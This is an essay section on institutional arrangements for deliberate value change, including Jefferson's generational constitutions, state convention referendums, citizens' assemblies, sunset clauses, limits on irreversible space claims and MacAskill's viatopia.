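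## Arrangements between drift and a convened reflection

People who decide only about the next step may never compare the present with where they started. To prevent this, a society could set a date in advance on which they must review the overall change. It could also put hard questions to citizens chosen by lot, give its biggest commitments an end date, or forbid a few irreversible steps and leave everything else alone. These arrangements let gradual value change continue and add deliberation at certain points. Whether they work depends a good deal on who can start the deliberation and who can stop it.

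### A constitution for each generation

Thomas Jefferson made the classic case for scheduled review in a letter to James Madison, written in Paris in September 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next. To find how long a generation lasts, he used a French mortality table and calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after about 19 years, because the majority that made it would no longer exist, and that enforcing it longer would be an act of "force and not of right". At the replacement rate assumed earlier for American adults, 1.5 per cent a year, the term would now be about 33 years.

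Jefferson foresaw the objection that laws need no expiry date because the living can repeal any they dislike. He replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation often keep a majority from getting its way. Suppose that two houses of parliament and a president each independently have an 80 per cent chance of wanting to keep a law. A law that stands until all three agree to repeal it would end 0.8 per cent of the time, while one that lapses unless all three agree to renew it would end 49 per cent of the time.

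Madison replied in February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He argued that the obstacles that block repeal would also block renewal. If lawmakers missed the date, most property rights would vanish and people would fight over them. A constitution that came up for renewal so often would breed factions and lose the respect given to old institutions, and the country might be left with no government. He added that the living owe something for what the dead have built, and for debts that earlier generations took on to repel an invader. He preferred to treat silence as consent to existing laws.

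Madison was right about the danger of a lapse, but silence is poor evidence of consent from people who cannot safely object, such as the enslaved people of his own state in 1790. In 1816 Jefferson suggested a milder arrangement, an opportunity to revise the constitution every 19 or 20 years, with the old one staying in force meanwhile.

### Asking voters for a convention

Fourteen American states have something like this in their constitutions, which require officials to ask voters every ten to twenty years whether to hold a convention. *The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America's Founding* (2025) explains that the people vote separately on whether to call a convention, who its delegates will be, and whether to accept what it proposes. The first vote is held on a schedule, so legislators who benefit from the present rules don't have to agree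 to start the process.

Voters nearly always reject calls for a state constitutional convention. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, from a website that favours conventions, lists 36 votes between 1986 and 2022, none of which led to a convention. The last successful call was in Rhode Island in 1984. Since 2017, support has ranged from 17 per cent in New York to 38 per cent in Rhode Island, where 62.4 per cent voted no, according to the State of Rhode Island's *2024 General Election* (2024). Michigan voted on 3 November 2026. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of votes in an early count were against a convention when the Associated Press called the result.

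*Conventional Wisdom?* (Lewis, Collens and Cutler, 2019) used two surveys of New York voters during the 2017 campaign to study why they rejected a constitutional convention. It found that the campaign's messages, the advice of prominent people and voters' own interests led many to avoid the risk of losing something they had. According to Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down*, unions, environmental groups, Planned Parenthood and officials of both main parties warned that rich interests could use a convention to weaken existing rights. Groups that already have rights in the constitution know what they could lose, while supporters can't be sure what a convention would give them.

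Spending follows the same pattern. In Alaska in 2022, the main group opposing a convention outspent its rivals 80 to 1, mostly with donations from outside the state, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska voters reject push to hold a constitutional convention* (2022). Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention* quotes another explanation from John Dinan, who studies state constitutions. When legislators propose a convention, they have usually argued about it in public first, but an automatic question can reach voters who have heard no discussion of it.

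A defender of the substitute view could say that the public has considered convening a reflection and rejected it in 36 of 38 votes since 1986. Michigan voters gave this reading some support when, on the night they turned down a convention, they approved limits on campaign contributions from certain utilities and government contractors, by about 82 per cent on an early count. As Popper would have expected, they agreed more easily on a particular evil than on an open-ended review. But younger people seem to want the review more. CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1* reported a poll from a month earlier that found 26 per cent of likely voters in favour, and 45 per cent of those under 30.

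Legislators have also blocked the process. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted for a convention than against it, but the legislatures insisted on a majority of everyone who had voted in that election, including those who left the question blank. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote on calling a convention at least every twenty years, but legislators have not put the question to voters since 1970. Ramos (2026) reports in *Stitt calls on Oklahoma voters to decide* that the governor called a vote himself in August 2026. OU Daily's *Current, former attorneys general say Stitt constitutional convention measure is illegal* reports that the vote is set for April 2027 and that the attorney general's office thinks the order violates the state constitution. An earlier plan, described in HPPR's *Oklahoma lawmakers eye constitutional convention* (2026), would have made sitting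 legislators the only delegates, which would defeat the purpose of bypassing them.

Florida convenes a constitution revision commission every twenty years without first holding a vote on whether to do so. Its members are mostly appointees of the governor and legislative leaders, and it sends amendments straight to the ballot. According to Ballotpedia's *Florida Constitution Revision Commission*, voters passed eight of its nine amendments in 1998 and all seven in 2018. The commission is harder to block than a convention, though legislators have tried. Voters refused to abolish it in 1980, and in 2022 about 54 per cent voted for abolition, short of the 60 per cent that an amendment needs. Carol Weissert, a political scientist interviewed by WGCU (2022), calls the commission "directly Jeffersonian" but would bar elected officials from it and stop it from bundling unrelated issues into one amendment.

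Florida's experience suggests that people will accept the results of a review they might not have voted to start. Scheduled review answers the objection that nobody decides on the direction of change. It also helps with losses that pass unnoticed, because it happens whether or not anyone is alarmed. But a twenty-year interval is too long for changes that could become permanent within a few years, and a review run by appointees does not give everyone an equal chance to be heard.

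### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is meant to provide that equal chance. Organisers invite people at random, choose from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education, and pay them to attend. Typically between 50 and 200 members hear experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. The Irish Convention included both citizens and politicians, but a later Irish assembly had 99 citizens and no politicians. It recommended legalising abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum.

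The lottery is not fully random, because only people who volunteer can be chosen. Organisers of a British assembly on climate change in 2020 wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. The organisers chose about 110 of them by age and education, which cannot correct for the fact that volunteers probably enjoy discussion more than other people do. *Reading List Preview* raised the same worry about a long reflection. Even a purely random draw can leave out small groups. An assembly of 100 would have a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population.

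Deliberative polls, devised by the American political scientist James Fishkin, measure how discussion changes opinion. Researchers question a random sample, bring some of them together for a few days with balanced briefings and experts, and then ask the same questions again. They compare the answers with those of people who stayed at home. In September 2019, 523 American voters took part in one over a long weekend near Dallas. The share of Republicans who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 per cent to 40 per cent. Democrats changed their views too, mostly moving away from expensive new programmes.

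These shifts are much larger than those found in the surveys of ordinary adults, and the comparison group makes it likely that the event caused them. Moral learning needs input like balanced information and conversation with opponents. But participants may have changed their answers partly out of politeness to strangers they had come to like, and people can change their answers on immigration policy without changing their values.

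Governments often ignore what assemblies recommend. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reported in 2020 that authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of the cases it could check. But it could check only 55 of 289, and governments that had acted were probably more willing to supply records. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter". They made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Another French assembly backed some form of assisted dying in 2023, but the National Assembly did not pass a bill at first reading until May 2025, by 305 votes to 199. In British Columbia in 2005, about 58 per cent of voters approved an assembly's new voting system, short of the 60 per cent the government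 required.

In most of these cases a government chose the question and the date, and could reject the result. Two places have reduced that power. In 2019 the German-speaking region of Belgium created a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot, who choose topics for new assemblies, and the region's parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations. Since 2017 Mongolian law has required a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution. Both still leave the final decision to elected politicians, who can reject good recommendations as well as bad ones.

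The largest attempts have been global. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people discussed the climate online for 68 hours. Organisers found the members by drawing points on a map weighted by population, so each stood for about 80 million people. No government had agreed to act on the result. The next year Meta commissioned a deliberative poll on bullying in virtual reality with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. This was closer to a representative sample of the world, or at least of its internet users, but the company picked the topic and was free to ignore the answers. Citizens' assemblies are therefore most useful for answering the objection that gradual change doesn't count everyone. They help least with irreversible steps, because somebody has to recognise such a step before an assembly can discuss it.

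### Commitments that expire

Sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, apply Jefferson's idea to one law at a time. The American constitution contained an unusual example, a clause that barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January of that year. The clause protected an atrocity for two decades, but because it had an end date, opponents could ban the imports with an ordinary law instead of a constitutional amendment.

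An end date can make legislators act on a law without making them deliberate about it. Congress let its ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, partly because doing nothing was easier than voting for renewal. When 16 surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act came up for renewal, Congress made 14 of them permanent.

MacAskill thinks the idea will matter much more once AI systems can enforce an agreement indefinitely. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he proposes that any major new law or institution should carry a clause requiring people to reauthorise it after a set time, such as 20 years. If AI has greatly sped up events, the period could instead be measured by the computation done since the law took effect. He would apply this above all to questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, including what rights to give AI systems and how to divide resources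 in space.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, an international project that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and had them in force four years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiring agreement can make cooperation easier because nobody has to accept a bad bargain forever. He also acknowledges that rivals may spend huge sums competing for influence as the renewal date approaches.

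A temporary commitment protects against permanent mistakes only if the situation after it lapses is reversible, so what happens then matters more than how long the commitment lasts. A 20-year ban on claiming other star systems leaves the choice open when it ends. A 20-year licence to claim them probably doesn't, because by then the settlers could be several light years away and unwilling to give anything back. The ban may also be hard to keep renewing. If its supporters have a 90 per cent chance of winning each renewal, it has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five.

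Anyone drafting a law can add a sunset clause, usually without much resistance, because it gives the law's opponents a second chance to defeat it. At the renewal date, anyone who would do better if the law lapsed can block renewal just by delaying.

### A short list of forbidden steps

People could restrict only the few steps that meet the criteria for dangerous irreversibility and leave the rest to ordinary change. *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of a clause, which MacAskill credits to Ord, that would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another example is a rule that no single country or company may harness most of the Sun's output or claim most of the reachable stars this century. MacAskill thinks lawyers could add the clause on travel to a new treaty or space law without much opposition, because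 hardly anyone expects it to matter soon.

The restraint could also begin automatically, for instance when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. People would then accept limits before they knew who stood to lose by them. The trigger would need careful definition, because the space economy is already at about half of 1 per cent by broad counts that include satellite television and navigation. Without some advance rule, MacAskill expects whoever seizes resources first to keep them, and he thinks large-scale settlement may happen only a few years after people realise it is coming.

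The countries able to take these steps are also the ones able to block the rules. A 2015 American law already lets citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. MacAskill is more hopeful about agreements when other parties would notice a violation. If the United States and China each limited how many power stations they built a year, either could respond to cheating by building more, so both would have a reason to comply. This works for power stations, and probably for large launches, but poorly for software that a company can improve in secret.

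A short list answers the objection from irreversible steps better than any other arrangement, and it requires far less control than a halt to all lasting change. But it does nothing to improve the values people will hold when the restraint ends. It can also miss dangers that arrive in many small steps, such as gradual disempowerment, because there may be no single act to put on the list.

### Viatopia as an aim

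MacAskill's viatopia is a broader answer, since it describes what all these arrangements might be for. Forethought's *Viatopia* gives his provisional list of conditions. Some are things a society would want whatever future it preferred, modelled on Rawls's primary goods: material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. Others help a society choose its direction. It should keep many futures possible, and its people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win over time, decisions should reflect what people care about, and these structures should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

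The steering conditions resemble Ord's loose version of the long reflection, in which options stay open and public conversation tracks the truth, much more than they resemble ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Viatopia has no separate period for reflection and no rule that people must finish reflecting before they act, so an economy could grow and some settlement could begin while the argument continued. Unlike a constitutional convention, which can't be held in part, viatopia can be approached by degrees, for example when a country teaches its children to argue well.

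This flexibility makes it hard to say when a society has failed. The conditions also conflict, since stable structures close off some options and rapid growth may use up others. MacAskill does not rank them, so his own complaint about piecemeal reform, that it gives people too little help in choosing between urgent goals, also applies to viatopia in a mild form. Goldstein and Salib's charge of illiberalism is weaker against this list than against the formal definition, because a liberal society could pursue every item by ordinary means.

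No single act would bring about viatopia, so people would have to build it in parts, each with its own opponents. MacAskill notes that researchers have long known better ways to vote than choosing a single candidate, yet major institutions have adopted almost none of them, because a new method changes who holds power. Other parts need no one's permission, such as the independent agency he suggests to rate AI models on how well they improve their users' judgement. The ratings would give companies a reason to offer a chatbot that questions its users, which many users would otherwise abandon.

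*How to Make the Future Better* also argues against spreading deliberation across many separate bodies. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five scores, one for each great challenge, such as digital minds or space, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If separate bodies handle the challenges independently, the expected value is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. If one decision-maker does equally well at all five, it is 1/6, or about 17 per cent, although the average score on each challenge is the same. Separate bodies do worse because at least one of them nearly always scores low, which pulls down the whole product. On this model, a single great reflection could be worth more than a dozen well-designed small ones.

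The result depends on multiplying the scores. If they are added instead, so that a bad decision about space does not ruin a good one about digital minds, concentrating the decisions gains nothing. The result also assumes that one decision-maker would do as well on average as many. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing, but warns that centralised power has a terrible record. If a single body went wrong, people would also have no one else's results to compare with its own.
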